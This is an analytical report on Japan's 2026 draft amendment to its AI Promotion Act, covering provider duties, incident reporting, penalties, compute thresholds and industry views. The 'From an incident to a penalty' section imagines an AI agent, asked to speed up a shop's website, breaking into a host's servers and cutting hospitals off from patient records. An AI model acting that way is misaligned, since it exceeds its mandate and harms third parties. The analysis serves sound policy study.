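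The LDP was more ambitious about domestic models. It wanted a Japanese platform for AI agents that matched the world's top models by 2027, under an economy ministry project with a budget of ¥387.3 billion for fiscal 2026. Even if the project succeeds, it would come too late to help the banks in 2026. Factory robots trained on excellent Japanese data also cannot replace a model that finds flaws in operating systems, so Japan would probably still need foreign developers' cooperation for cyber defence.

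The plan covers other extreme risks in less detail. The cabinet gave the police the main responsibility for responding to CBRNE terrorism (attacks with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive materials). The same item also covers cyberattacks and fraud. The only measure it gives as an example is improving the ability to handle cyber incidents, which would do little to stop a chatbot from helping someone make a pathogen.

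#### Five days for comments

The public could comment from Friday 19 June to Tuesday 23 June, which gave companies three working days. The Japan Association of New Economy objected to the short comment period and noted that it had made a similar complaint about the consultation on the Act's guideline.

The association did not oppose a review of the Act, but it wanted officials to consult industry widely and avoid excessive regulation. It preferred voluntary action under the guidelines, and asked that companies that followed them face less liability, because it said they would otherwise have little incentive to comply. The lack of incentive is a fair criticism of soft law, but a company that could escape liability by following vague guidelines would have less reason to look for dangers the guidelines did not mention.

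Officials received about 9,000 comments. Shinnosuke Fukuoka, a lawyer on the expert panel, suspected that bots had written many of them and wanted technical measures to prevent this. Another member, Arisa Ema, said the comments also raised concerns about human rights and the environment, and that the government should not neglect these while it concentrated on security. The panel discussed the results three days after the consultation closed. The passage on reviewing the Act did not change in substance between the June draft and the July plan.

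### The review begins

The government had decided to review the law well before the autumn. On 26 June the panel's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, announced a new working group on AI rules because of the growing risks from AI and cyberattacks. Naoto Ikegai had just asked for a place where specialists could concentrate on the subject, and said the work would have to go beyond the AI Promotion Act. Kimi Onoda, then the minister for AI strategy, promised to review the Act and take part in international talks on governing advanced AI.

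The panel first saw the group's membership and programme four months later, on 26 October. Most of that meeting was about life in 2030 rather than regulation, because on 1 October Takaichi had asked Onoda's successor, Toshiharu Furukawa, and two other ministers to work out by the end of the year how AI could transform society and which rules should change to allow it. By 2030, for example, people might receive public benefits without having to apply. The secretariat also reported that only 8.9% of workers in medicine and care said their employers had adopted or were trying out generative AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示 AI法改正の議論や指標づくりへ作業部会* (2026).

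The working group had seven members, including George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo. Its task was to consider how the law should deal with the risk that misuse or unexpected behaviour of high-performance AI could seriously threaten people's lives and safety. This covered more than the cyberattacks that had alarmed the government in April, since it could include help with weapons and AI acting outside its developer's control. The group's stated purpose was still narrower than the LDP's agenda because it left out copyright, which had taken up much of the party's argument for using Article 16 more forcefully.

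The secretariat planned the first meeting for 28 October, with an amendment to the AI Promotion Act on the agenda. The group had an outline by 18 November, three weeks later, which suggests that officials had prepared much of it over the summer.

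## The draft amendment of November 2026: duties, orders and penalties

The draft amendment would require providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures, report serious incidents and answer officials' questions. Providers could be penalized only for refusing a request for a report or disobeying an order. This would still be a major change, because companies' only duty under the AI Promotion Act now is to cooperate. The government has not yet turned the outline into a bill, so none of these rules is binding.

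### Three drafts in just over two weeks

The working group on the amendment first met on 28 October 2026. Three of its seven members, Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Ikegai, had helped write the 2024 proposal for a law with penalties. Shishido chaired the group, and the other three members were a computing professor, the head of ABEJA and a representative of Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation.

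Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the meeting and told the group that arguing over whether to tighten or loosen regulation was no longer enough. A year earlier, as an LDP politician, he had wanted the government to use Article 16 against OpenAI over Sora 2.

The minutes do not name the members who spoke after him. According to 日本時事新聞, one thought that Article 16 worked in some areas but not others, and that it might be time to require some disclosures by law. Another noted that Article 16 is written for cases where an infringement has already happened, and asked whether officials should be able to demand a report when harm is only likely. Another comment was that sector laws apply close to the point of use, which leaves the development and testing of models without rules.

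Other members did not want an AI law to cover every risk that involves AI. They warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. Another concern was that rules the state could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese companies.

The proposal then went through three versions:

| Date | Who presented it | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | The working group's secretariat | A duty to take safety measures, reports to the state, recommendations, and orders backed by penalties |
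| 18 November | The working group, as an outline of its final report | Separate duties to report grave harm and to answer requests, a larger role for J-AISI, indirect penalties only, and coverage of foreign services |
| 27 November | The AI Strategy Expert Panel | Examples of the safeguards required, reports of concrete risks as well as actual harm, and guidelines for the technical details |

The secretariat presented its draft at the closed meeting where six AI companies gave their views, so it had settled on duties and penalties before the group heard from the companies. The companies may have had more influence on the next version. 日本時事新聞 notes that several points in the outline of 18 November match their requests, such as consistency with foreign laws and protection for trade secrets.

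The group held its third meeting by circulating that outline among its members instead of gathering to discuss it. Approving a text this way is quick but does little to test it.

### What the government does not want to regulate

In the 18 November outline, the working group said it would be inappropriate to regulate the development or use of AI as such. It saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI and making Japan more competitive. Existing laws and guidelines would still deal with most risks, and the group rejected a general law covering all AI risks.

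The group made an exception for unknown risks that current law cannot handle, and for areas where harm on an unprecedented scale is becoming a real possibility. It had in mind AI that is misused for cyberattacks or CBRNE terrorism, or that behaves unexpectedly and seriously disrupts society. Covering unexpected behaviour would begin to fill the gap the study group left in 2025 on AI escaping human control.

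The secretariat had drawn the boundary on 11 November with a simple grid, which looks like this with the risks that the group later specified:

| | Cyberattacks, CBRNE terrorism, grave unexpected behaviour | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance AI | New statutory duties | Existing laws and guidelines |
| Other AI | Existing laws and guidelines | Existing laws and guidelines |

For example, the amendment would apply if a frontier chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent. It would not apply if the same chatbot gave an employer biased advice about job applicants, because the amendment does not cover that kind of risk. It also would not apply if a fraudster used a small, cheap model to write convincing emails.

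The grid keeps the law narrow, and most Japanese companies could ignore it. But the grid assumes that grave harm comes from the most capable models. An attacker could also combine several weaker models, or give an ordinary one good tools, and the state would have no new powers over the companies that supplied them.

The secretariat also wanted to prioritise rules for providers over rules for users, because no sector law makes a general-purpose chatbot safe. It thought criminal law and sector laws could deal with most misuse by users. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news item relaying a Kyodo News report, confirms that the amendment would not penalise people for using AI. A hacker who used AI would still be liable under the Penal Code.

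### Which services the law would cover

A service would come under the new duties only if its AI was capable enough and enough people in Japan used it.

#### Capability

The AI would have to be able to play a central part in causing grave harm to society. The word "central" separates such AI from the many ordinary products an attacker may use, such as a translation tool that polishes a threatening message. A model that finds a flaw in a power company's network and writes the code to exploit it, however, supplies most of the skill the attack needs. The panel has not decided exactly what counts as central.

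The working group planned to consider excluding services whose specifications make them low-risk, for instance because they serve one purpose. A system that only reads chest X-rays would clearly qualify. A system that only designs proteins, or only looks for security flaws, is just as specialised but could be much more dangerous. The exclusion makes sense if officials look at what each service can do, but exempting every specialised product would be a mistake.

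#### Use in Japan

The group reasoned that a Japanese law should cover only services that could cause grave harm in Japan. It also wanted providers to be able to tell that the law applied to them, so it proposed considering how much people in Japan use a service. According to Infobae, which draws on a summary of the 27 November text by the website Startup Fortune, the law would cover a service only if it had enough users in Japan to pose a risk. Services with no expected users in Japan and no link to the country would be exempt.

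This test is fair to providers but only loosely related to the danger. Suppose a criminal in another country attacks a Japanese hospital using a model that nobody in Japan can buy. Because the provider has no Japanese users, it would have no duty to prevent the attack or tell Japanese officials about it, and Japan would have to rely on the provider's home country. Most developers of the strongest models also want Japanese customers, so the test would miss fewer models than this example may suggest.

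#### Foreign providers

The panel wrote that a foreign service should "naturally" come under the law if people in Japan use it to a certain extent. This goes further than the AI Promotion Act, whose January 2025 draft had no explicit rule on foreign businesses. The panel named no companies, but Jiji Press believes it had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The Seoul Economic Daily, as cited by Infobae, adds Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

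As under the 2024 proposal, an order would be much harder to enforce against a company with no Japanese office. After its second meeting, the working group still listed how to make foreign providers comply as an open question.

#### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many Japanese companies sell services built on a model that another company runs. The working group thought it reasonable for the company that supplies the AI to take the safety measures. It was wary of imposing the same duties on every company that merely incorporates AI whose safety the law already secures.

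If an insurer built a customer chatbot on an American developer's model, the developer would have to make the model refuse to help with weapons, and the insurer would probably have no new duties. This is sensible, because the insurer cannot inspect or retrain the model, and having many insurers repeat the same tests would not make anyone safer.

The group's argument for sparing downstream companies works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. If a start-up downloads a powerful one, strips out its safeguards and sells access to it, no upstream provider controls what the model does. The start-up should then count as the provider, and the argument would not apply to it. The position of the developer that published the weights is less clear, since it may not be offering a service at all. On 28 October, members had raised the even harder case of open-weight models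 whose developers nobody can identify.

#### Models that a developer keeps to itself

On 11 November, the secretariat left open whether the law should regulate research, development or only the provision of services. A week later, the working group proposed duties for "AI service providers", meaning those who provide information-processing services that use AI. IT之家 says the duties would fall on companies that develop and operate high-performance AI, but it too says the penalties would apply only to companies whose services have a certain number of users in Japan.

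A developer that trained a dangerous model and used it only in its own laboratory would therefore probably have no duties under the amendment. This gap dates back to the voluntary guidelines drafted in 2017, but it is more serious now that the government is worried about AI breaking into other companies' systems, because an agent could do that during a test, before it has any customers.

The law could have exempted ordinary research and still required a developer to tell the state when a model got out of a test environment. The argument for exempting laboratories is that researchers need to build and study unsafe systems to make safe ones, and that most experiments endanger nobody.

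### What a provider would have to do

#### Safety measures

A covered provider would have to take measures against the specified risks. To prevent misuse, it would have to make its AI refuse questions about matters such as how to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It would also have to guard against unexpected behaviour. IT之家 gives the example of stopping AI from breaking into another company's servers when nobody intended it to.

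In its guideline of December 2025, the headquarters already asks every AI company to assess the risk of criminal misuse and prevent unintended behaviour. The amendment would make a small part of that advice legally binding on a few companies, and add the CBRNE risks that the guideline left out.

The government would put the technical details into guidelines, which it could change as models change. This is a good answer to the objection that a statute cannot keep up with AI, since a filter that works on a chatbot in 2027 may do little to restrain an agent in 2029. However, the Diet would be voting on a duty before officials had decided what it requires in practice, and a provider could not tell from the Act alone what it had to build.

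It is also unclear how strict the duty would be. No safeguard stops every misuse, but the proposal would require measures rather than results, so a single failure would presumably not be a breach. Officials would have to judge whether the measures as a whole were adequate, which requires knowledge that the developer has and they mostly lack.

The reported duties do not require a provider to get approval before releasing a model, or to wait while officials test it. A careless provider could therefore release a model without testing its safeguards and wait for the government to find any problem, though a careful one would test them first because it could not otherwise know whether they worked.

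#### Identity checks

Refusing all questions about cyberattacks would also hurt the people who defend against them. An engineer at a bank may need working attack code to test whether the bank's own servers are vulnerable.

Infobae, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, reports that providers would have to check the identity or attributes of people who use AI that is highly capable of cyberattacks. An attribute could be a person's job or employer. A provider could then refuse an anonymous user but help an engineer who had shown that she works for a bank.

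Identity checks would be a better rule than a blanket refusal. But they would require people to hand over personal information, and criminals can steal a verified engineer's login. They would also work only while the provider controls access to the model. The report of these checks comes second-hand from one newspaper, so they are less certain to be in the bill than the duty to take safety measures.

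#### Reports and answers

Providers would have to report to the state when they detected grave harm or, in the 27 November version, a concrete risk of it. They would also have to submit a report when officials asked for one. The panel has not set a deadline for incident reports.

*Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo*, a report by Vietnam's state broadcaster VOV, says that reportable incidents would include malfunctions of the AI itself. It quotes Shiozaki as saying that all the rules were meant to let the state obtain full information about AI when necessary or in an emergency. The LDP made this argument in May, and it explains why the proposal is stricter about information than about safety.

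The duty to report a concrete risk also addresses the member's objection that Article 16 applies too late. If a provider's tests showed that a model already on sale could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the provider would have to report this even if no one had yet tried it. Under the current Act, officials may never learn of such a result.

"Concrete" will need a definition, though. Testers at large developers routinely find ways around safeguards. Officials would receive more reports than they could read if every such finding counted as concrete, but would learn of a weakness only after someone had exploited it if none did. A workable definition might depend on how quickly the provider can fix the problem and how much harm the problem could cause before then.

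The working group also wanted to avoid duplicating reports made under other laws, and to handle trade secrets carefully. Providers will be more willing to report fully if they trust the government to keep the information safe.

### What J-AISI would do

On 11 November, the working group still had to discuss J-AISI's role. A week later, expanding that role was one of five subjects the group wanted to put into law.

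The group did not say how far J-AISI's work should expand. Infobae reports that the institute might carry out technical investigations for the state. For example, after an incident it could try to reproduce what the AI did, check whether the provider's fix works, and tell officials what to ask next. Without such help, officials would find it hard to judge a provider's answers.

A place in the Act could also make the institute easier to fund, but it would not necessarily give it a right of access to models. With a power to demand reports, the state could see what a provider wrote about its tests, but J-AISI might still be unable to run its own tests on the model. A company with weak safeguards may write a reassuring report in good faith because it has not looked hard enough for problems.

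Making J-AISI an investigator may leave developers less willing to show it an unreleased model voluntarily, if its findings could lead to an order against them. The government could reduce this risk by keeping voluntary tests separate from investigations, with different staff and limits on what the two teams share, though this is difficult for such a small institute. But voluntary access is of little use if the companies of most concern never offer it.

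The minister in charge of AI strategy, Toshiharu Furukawa, also wanted to use J-AISI's expertise to assess risks and share information with other countries. Sharing information may be the most useful part of J-AISI's work, because foreign institutes' test results could help it ask providers the right questions.

### From an incident to a penalty

Suppose the amendment is in force and an American company offers an AI agent that writes and runs software. Three million people in Japan use it, and it is capable enough to come under the law. A Japanese shop asks the agent to make its website faster. The agent traces the delay to the company that hosts the site, breaks into its servers through an unknown flaw and changes the settings. A group of hospitals keeps patient records on the same servers and cannot open them for a night.

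1. The provider detects the break-in the next morning, when its monitoring system flags the agent's activity. Its safeguards have failed, perhaps because it never tested for this. It faces no penalty under the amendment for either the failure or the missing tests.
2. The provider has to report the incident to the state, assuming that a night without patient records counts as grave harm. If it says nothing, it breaches its duty, but it probably still faces no penalty.
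3. Officials hear about the problem from the hospitals and ask the provider for a report on what the agent did and why. **Punishment first becomes possible here, if the provider refuses to answer.**
4. The provider answers. Officials, perhaps with J-AISI's help, conclude that the agent could do the same thing again. They recommend that the provider limit which outside systems the agent can reach. The provider can decline if it has a valid reason, for instance because it has already solved the problem in another way.
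5. If the provider ignores the recommendation without a valid reason, the state orders it to act. The provider is now legally bound to make the correction.
6. If the provider disobeys the order, the state can penalise it.

A provider that cooperated throughout would pay nothing under the amendment, however careless it had been. The hospitals might sue for damages, but they would have to rely on the same general laws as today.

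It is not completely clear whether penalties apply at the second step. The working group's list of provisions of 18 November included penalties for breaching the "reporting duty", which could cover a failure to report an incident unprompted. But the group's explanation of its approach referred to penalising companies that do not respond to the authorities, and Infobae's account of the final version mentions only orders and requests for reports. The group had also been imprecise about the fourth step, where one passage suggested penalties for ignoring a recommendation. By 27 November the panel had apparently decided to penalise companies for breaching an order but not for ignoring a recommendation.

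If providers face no penalty for failing to report an incident, the draft is weakest when officials have no other way to learn of it. In the example, officials would find out anyway because the hospitals could not open their files. But if a chatbot had helped someone plan the release of a pathogen, the only evidence might be in the provider's logs. A provider that kept quiet would then avoid the request that makes punishment possible, because officials cannot ask about an incident they don't know about.

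There is a reasonable argument against punishing every failure to report. Companies may honestly disagree about whether a risk is concrete, and fear of a fine could lead them to report trivial problems or stop looking for serious ones. A penalty only for knowingly concealing grave harm would avoid most of these problems. It would be a narrow exception to the group's preference for indirect penalties, and it would not punish anyone for how they develop or use AI.

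Speed is also a problem, because an agent attacking hospitals can do a lot of damage while officials write a recommendation, consider the provider's reasons and prepare an order. On 28 October, members of the working group raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake. The group later rejected direct penalties, and the reported version has no emergency order that would let the state skip the recommendation. It is also unclear whether an order could require a provider to suspend a service altogether or only to improve its safeguards.

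Most large developers would probably fix a problem like the one in the example before any official asked, because leaving it alone would be embarrassing and expensive. The reports would matter more to them than the orders. The orders are for providers described as malicious and uncooperative in *일본, AI 안전 의무 법제화 추진*, a summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS of an article in the Mainichi newspaper. Such companies are also the least likely to have an office in Japan.

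### When it could become law

On 9 November, at an international conference on AI security organised by the French government, Prime Minister Takaichi publicly committed to reviewing the Act and related rules. 日本時事新聞 reports that the review had already been one of five topics on 22 October at the first meeting of a new council on AI and digital reform, chaired by the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara. Another topic was how the law should treat contracts made by AI agents. The council was also collecting companies' complaints about rules that hinder AI, so the government was preparing to loosen some rules while it tightened others.

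The council expected to work out stronger AI governance after the new year. The Mainichi, as relayed by SBS, reported that the government would decide the overall shape of the reform by the end of 2026. The two dates are compatible if the government settles the main points in December and leaves the details for later. The panel's outline of 27 November is consistent with that sequence.

The next steps are a public consultation and talks with the ruling coalition parties. Jiji Press reports that the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. VOV and Infobae both report that the government aims to amend the law in the 2027 ordinary session. If the session follows the usual calendar, the Diet could pass the amendment by June 2027.

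This schedule is tight because officials have yet to settle the capability test, the number of users and the penalties. A long consultation would make it tighter, but a consultation as short as the one on the revised AI Basic Plan would be hard to defend for a law that lets the state punish companies.

The duties would probably start some time after the law passed, because providers need to see the guidelines before they can follow them, and officials can hardly finish the guidelines before the Diet settles the text. Even if everything goes to plan, the first binding safety duties are therefore unlikely to apply before late 2027.

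## What the draft leaves open: thresholds, fines, inspections and reporting deadlines

The expert panel's outline of 27 November 2026 leaves most of the numbers for later. The panel has not decided how capable a model must be, or how many people in Japan must use it, before its provider has duties. It also has not decided how large a fine can be, how soon a provider must report an incident or whether officials may inspect companies. Foreign laws set figures for most of these, but they impose different duties and punish different failures, so the same figure could have a very different effect in Japan.

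### Training compute or tested ability

A provider needs a more exact test than "a central part in causing grave harm" to know whether the law covers its model. Infobae reports that one possible measure is training compute.

The working group compared the EU's threshold with the one used in some American states, according to 日本時事新聞. Under EU law, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. California and some other states set the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10²⁶ FLOP.

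Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token. In the EU, its developer would have the extra duties for systemic risk unless it convinced the European Commission that the model was an exception. In California, the model would need two and a half times as much compute to count as a frontier model.

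If Japan copied California's figure, the new duties would not cover this model, even if it could break into a power company's network by itself. The provider could have duties under the EU's figure even if the model had no dangerous capabilities.

Compute has practical advantages as a threshold. A developer can calculate it before training starts, officials can check it against the number of chips and how long they ran, and nobody has to run a dangerous test. According to 日本時事新聞, the working group asked for predictable duties and clear standards in its outline of 18 November. A compute threshold meets that request better than any description of harm does.

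#### What compute misses

The amount of compute used to build a model doesn't measure what the model can do. At the working group's first meeting, one member said that the compute needed would keep falling, so the law would also have to classify models by measuring their abilities.

If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 would take 10²⁵ in 2028 and 5 × 10²⁴ in 2029. The 2029 model would be as dangerous as the 2026 one but would fall below even the EU's threshold. The halving rate is only an illustration, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same result.

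A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Or it can let a model work longer on each problem after training, which doesn't add to the training compute. A small model trained mainly to find security flaws may also be better at it than a much larger general model. All of this matters for cyberattacks, the risk that led the government to review the law.

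#### What a capability test would need

To test a model's capabilities, an evaluator first has to choose tasks. For cyberattacks, the evaluator could give the model a copy of a company's network with unpublished flaws and see whether it can break in and take data without expert help. Biological weapons are harder to test for, because nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a pathogen. An evaluator could instead compare how well untrained people plan a harmless substitute task using the model and using an ordinary internet search.

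Officials also need to decide how often a model must succeed at breaking in before the rules cover it. Even a low success rate could justify covering a model, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model breaks in once in ten tries on average and the tries are independent, 20 tries give about an 88% chance of at least one success.

The conditions of the test matter as much as the tasks. The evaluator should switch off the safeguards, because a refusal shows only that they work, and give the model the tools and time that a real attacker would have. A provider that doesn't want the law to cover its model has a reason to test with poor tools or stop early. J-AISI or another outsider would therefore have to run the tests or repeat some of them, and would need access to the model.

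Testing also makes a developer's duties harder to predict, since the result can't be known until the model exists, and a major update could change it. Using both measures would probably work best. Developers would have to test any model above a compute threshold, and the full duties would depend on the result. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer of the model above would have to test it but might have no further duties if it scored poorly. Officials would also need a way to require a test of a smaller model when they had evidence that it was dangerous, such as a warning from a foreign institute.

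This would fit advice that seven members of the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council gave in June, before the draft existed. In *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (落合, 中室 and colleagues, 2026), they recommended moving from detailed specifications to rules based on performance and results. They also wanted AI companies to be able to predict how the law would apply to them, which is harder with a capability test than with a threshold set as a number of operations.

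South Korea's AI law, which took effect on 22 January 2026, shows the problems a vague category can cause. *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (Mok, 2026) criticises the law's loose definition of "high-impact AI", which covers uses such as health care and loan decisions. The science ministry has 30 days to confirm whether a system qualifies and can take up to 30 more, so some companies may have to delay a launch. In a survey of 101 local AI start-ups by the country's Startup Alliance, 98% had no system in place for complying.

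The Japanese category is much narrower, so most Japanese start-ups would not have this problem, but a developer close to its boundary would. "Central part" is no clearer than "high-impact". The government could reduce the uncertainty by publishing worked examples and setting a deadline for its own answers.

### How many users

For the number of users, South Korea has a set of figures that serve a related purpose. There, a foreign AI company must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of these conditions, according to Cho (2026), in *Could you be fined for AI content?*:

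- worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $680 million);
- revenue in South Korea of 10 billion won;
- an average of more than a million daily users in the country.

Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) names only OpenAI and Google as companies that currently qualify. A million people is about 2% of South Korea's population, and the same share of Japan's population is about 2.4 million.

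A figure that high would work badly in Japan as a condition for safety duties. A developer might sell a powerful tool for finding software flaws to 300 security firms in Japan and have only a few thousand users, yet one stolen login would be enough for an attack on a hospital. The number of users is a poor guide to how much harm a single criminal can do, though it is a good guide to how many people an ordinary fault will affect. A low user threshold, or an alternative test based on revenue as in South Korea, would leave fewer gaps.

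The Korean duty to appoint a representative may be more useful to Japan than the figures, because officials would at least have somebody in Tokyo to send a demand to. A company could still refuse to appoint one.

### How large a fine

The panel's text sets no maximum fine and says only that the amount should be set with reference to other Japanese digital laws. Nikkei had reported fines of up to ¥100 million (about $627,000), according to Infobae, but that figure may change or be dropped when the bill is drafted.

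The working group's own table of foreign laws gives the EU's maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that of California and some other states as $1 million. South Korea's is 30 million won, or about $20,400. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion a year, the maximum fines would compare like this:

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of turnover | Time the company takes to earn it |
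|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| California | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| Japan, as reported by Nikkei | $627,000 | 0.003% | 16 minutes |
| South Korea | $20,400 | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |

The fines apply to different conduct. The EU can fine a provider for breaching its safety duties, while Japan would fine one only for disobeying an order or refusing a request for a report. According to Mok, the Korean fine is for breaching the labelling rules. South Korea is not imposing penalties during the law's first year. A low maximum fine in Japan would be less of a problem if most companies obeyed orders anyway.

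Whether developers would obey depends on what the order costs them. If the state ordered the same developer to switch off a function of its AI agent that earns $5 million a week in Japan, obeying for a month would cost about $20 million, while a single fine at Nikkei's figure would cost $627,000. Even a new fine every week would be cheaper than obeying, so the fines would give the company no financial reason to comply. It might still obey because publicly defying the order would damage its relations with customers and with regulators elsewhere.

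A maximum fine of ¥100 million would be 5% of turnover for a small Japanese developer that earns ¥2 billion a year, a larger share than the EU's percentage would take from a very large company. A fixed maximum therefore puts the most pressure on the companies least able to resist the state. A maximum based on turnover would be fairer and would give large companies a financial reason to obey.

But a larger fine helps only if Japan can collect it, so its size matters most for large foreign developers with Japanese subsidiaries and customers.

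Faisal (2026) reports in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* that individuals could also face up to a year in prison. Infobae's more detailed account of the outline mentions only fines, so the claim needs confirmation. A prison term could also punish the wrong people, because Japanese police can arrest only those employees of a foreign developer who work in Japan, and they may have no control over the model.

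### 15 days or 72 hours

According to Infobae, the panel mentioned California's usual 15-day deadline for reporting grave harm or a concrete risk of it, and the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois laws due to apply in 2027.

A reporting deadline is of little use until the law defines when the period starts. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident, and requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The wording of the Japanese outline also suggests that the period would start at detection, but a provider can detect something unusual well before it understands what happened.

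The earlier example of an AI agent that breaks into a web host's servers and locks hospitals out of their records shows the difference. Suppose the agent breaks in on the night of Monday 1 March. The provider's monitoring system raises an alert at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the engineers confirm the cause at 5 p.m. on Friday.

| Deadline | If the alert starts the clock | If confirmation starts the clock |
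|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | Friday 5 March, 9 a.m. | Monday 8 March, 5 p.m. |
| 15 days | Wednesday 17 March | Saturday 20 March |

If the report is due 72 hours after the alert, the company must file it eight hours before its engineers know what happened, so it will be incomplete and perhaps wrong. If the deadline is 15 days, officials could not warn other web hosts for more than two weeks, while three million people in Japan kept using the agent. That is too long to give officials information at the first signs of trouble, as the LDP wanted.

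Japan could ask the provider for a short notice within 72 hours of the alert, covering what it knows so far, and a full report within 15 days. The short notice should not count against a provider that later corrects it, because lawyers would otherwise delay it until they considered every sentence legally safe.

A concrete risk is harder to date than an accident. For example, on Monday a tester might get a model to give usable instructions for making a pathogen, on Thursday a colleague might repeat the result, and a week later a senior manager might accept it. If the reporting period started with the manager's decision, a slow company would get more time than a quick one. It would be better to start it when staff have good reason to believe the risk is real, and to have companies keep dated records of their tests.

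Google asked for a much narrower duty in its paper for the working group. It wanted reports limited to cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan, and aligned with existing reports on cyber incidents. Aligning the reports is reasonable, because several companies may already have to report a break-in like the one above. But if providers reported only actual damage, the state would learn that a model could help make a pathogen only after somebody had used it to make one. The panel rejected that limit when it included concrete risks.

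Anthropic Japan accepted a binding duty to report incidents and also proposed a risk report every six months. Regular reports would let officials follow a developer's tests and safeguards over time. They could not replace quick warnings, because a model can be released and cause harm well within six months.

### Whether officials could inspect companies

Nikkei had reported that officials might inspect companies with weak safeguards. But according to Infobae, under the panel's text of 27 November the government would consider whether it needs the power to inspect and, if it created one, would limit it and protect trade secrets. The LDP volunteers had included inspections in their 2024 proposal.

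The best reason for inspections is that penalties depend on knowing whether a provider has obeyed. If the state orders a company to limit what its agent can reach, a letter from the company is weak proof that it has done so. An inspector could check the agent's settings, read the logs and copy records before anyone deleted them. Even rare inspections would encourage companies to write more careful reports.

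The objection about secrecy is also serious. A developer's records can include its training methods, details of its safeguards and unfixed flaws in other companies' software. Competitors would pay for the training methods, and criminals would pay for the safeguard details and the flaws. If an official took copies back to the office, hackers would have a new target. SB Intuitions asked the government to request only what it needs and not to make handing over trade secrets too burdensome.

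Strict limits could deal with much of this. Inspectors could read sensitive records on the company's own computers without copying them, and would rarely need the model's weights to check whether a safeguard was running. The government could also allow inspections only after a serious incident, or when it had reason to think a company had lied or disobeyed an order.

Where a developer keeps its staff and records is a harder problem for inspectors than secrecy. An American developer's Tokyo office may have mostly sales staff and lawyers, while its engineers and logs are in California, where Japanese officials cannot search without American consent. Officials could therefore inspect very little of a foreign developer's work, even if they could inspect a Japanese developer thoroughly.

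For foreign developers, remote access to particular logs or a report from an outside auditor trusted by both sides would be more useful than a visit. Officials could ask for either under the planned power to demand reports, if the bill defines that power broadly enough. An inspection power would still be useful for companies with staff and servers in Japan, but it would not solve the problem that led the government to amend the Act.

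### What companies and critics want

Before the hearing on 11 November, the Cabinet Office asked six companies how they saw the risks of AI, including cyberattacks and CBRNE terrorism, how they were addressing them, and what hard or soft law they thought Japan needed. It later published papers from Anthropic Japan, Google, SB Intuitions and the telecommunications company NTT, though 日本時事新聞 could not extract the text of NTT's. It did not publish those of OpenAI Japan and Sakana AI, so outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI, one of the companies the government apparently has in mind, told the working group about binding duties.

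Anthropic Japan gave the clearest support for hard law. It said voluntary efforts by AI developers were "insufficient" and backed clear rules and government oversight, both only for developers of the most advanced models. It also wanted countries to accept one another's requirements, so that one evaluation and one report would be enough everywhere. Reports to the Hiroshima Process would count towards the legal duty to report.

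Anthropic has a commercial interest in this because a large developer that already tests its models can meet such rules more easily than a new competitor. That does not make the argument wrong, and the company was asking for rules that would bind it too. The proposal on Hiroshima reports is weaker. Using those reports could save a developer some paperwork, but they are public and nobody checks them, so officials could not learn from them about a dangerous result that the developer wanted to keep secret.

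Google advised against a "rigid approach" to frontier AI and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company offers its AI. The reported draft largely matches this request, since it requires no approval or waiting period before release. This sensibly avoids delay for ordinary products, but safeguards on a model that can help make biological weapons are most useful before release. If the developer publishes the weights, that may be the only time anyone can stop the model from spreading.

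Google also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, whatever its size or home country and whether or not it publishes its models' weights. Anthropic Japan wanted to limit the rules to frontier developers. The working group came closer to Anthropic's position on capability, but agreed with Google that a company's home country should make no difference.

SB Intuitions cared even more about equal treatment. It warned that if the rules did not cover services supplied from abroad, the burden would fall on the companies that took precautions in Japan, and it asked for a system that worked the same way wherever a provider or its servers were. The panel's decision to cover foreign services meets this request on paper. In June, the members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council had also called for stronger enforcement to keep competition fair. They saw reform as more than loosening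 rules and thought some risks would justify new or stricter ones.

All six witnesses at the hearing were companies. No hospital, power company or consumer group gave evidence, although an attack would hurt them. Professors took part as members of the working group, but the minutes do not name speakers, so it is hard to tell their views from those of the business members. The public consultation should give others a better chance to comment if it lasts longer than the June consultation on the AI Basic Plan.

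Civil liberties groups may have the most to say about the reported plan to check the identity of people who use AI that is highly capable of cyberattacks. Criticizing South Korea's AI law, Mok cites an earlier rule there that was meant to protect the public but turned out badly. From 2009, it required websites to register users' real names, and South Korea's Constitutional Court struck it down in 2012. Japan's checks would affect far fewer people if they applied only to the most dangerous functions, but providers would still hold a list of security engineers and their employers, which would be valuable to attackers.

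## How the 2026 draft compares with earlier Japanese technology laws

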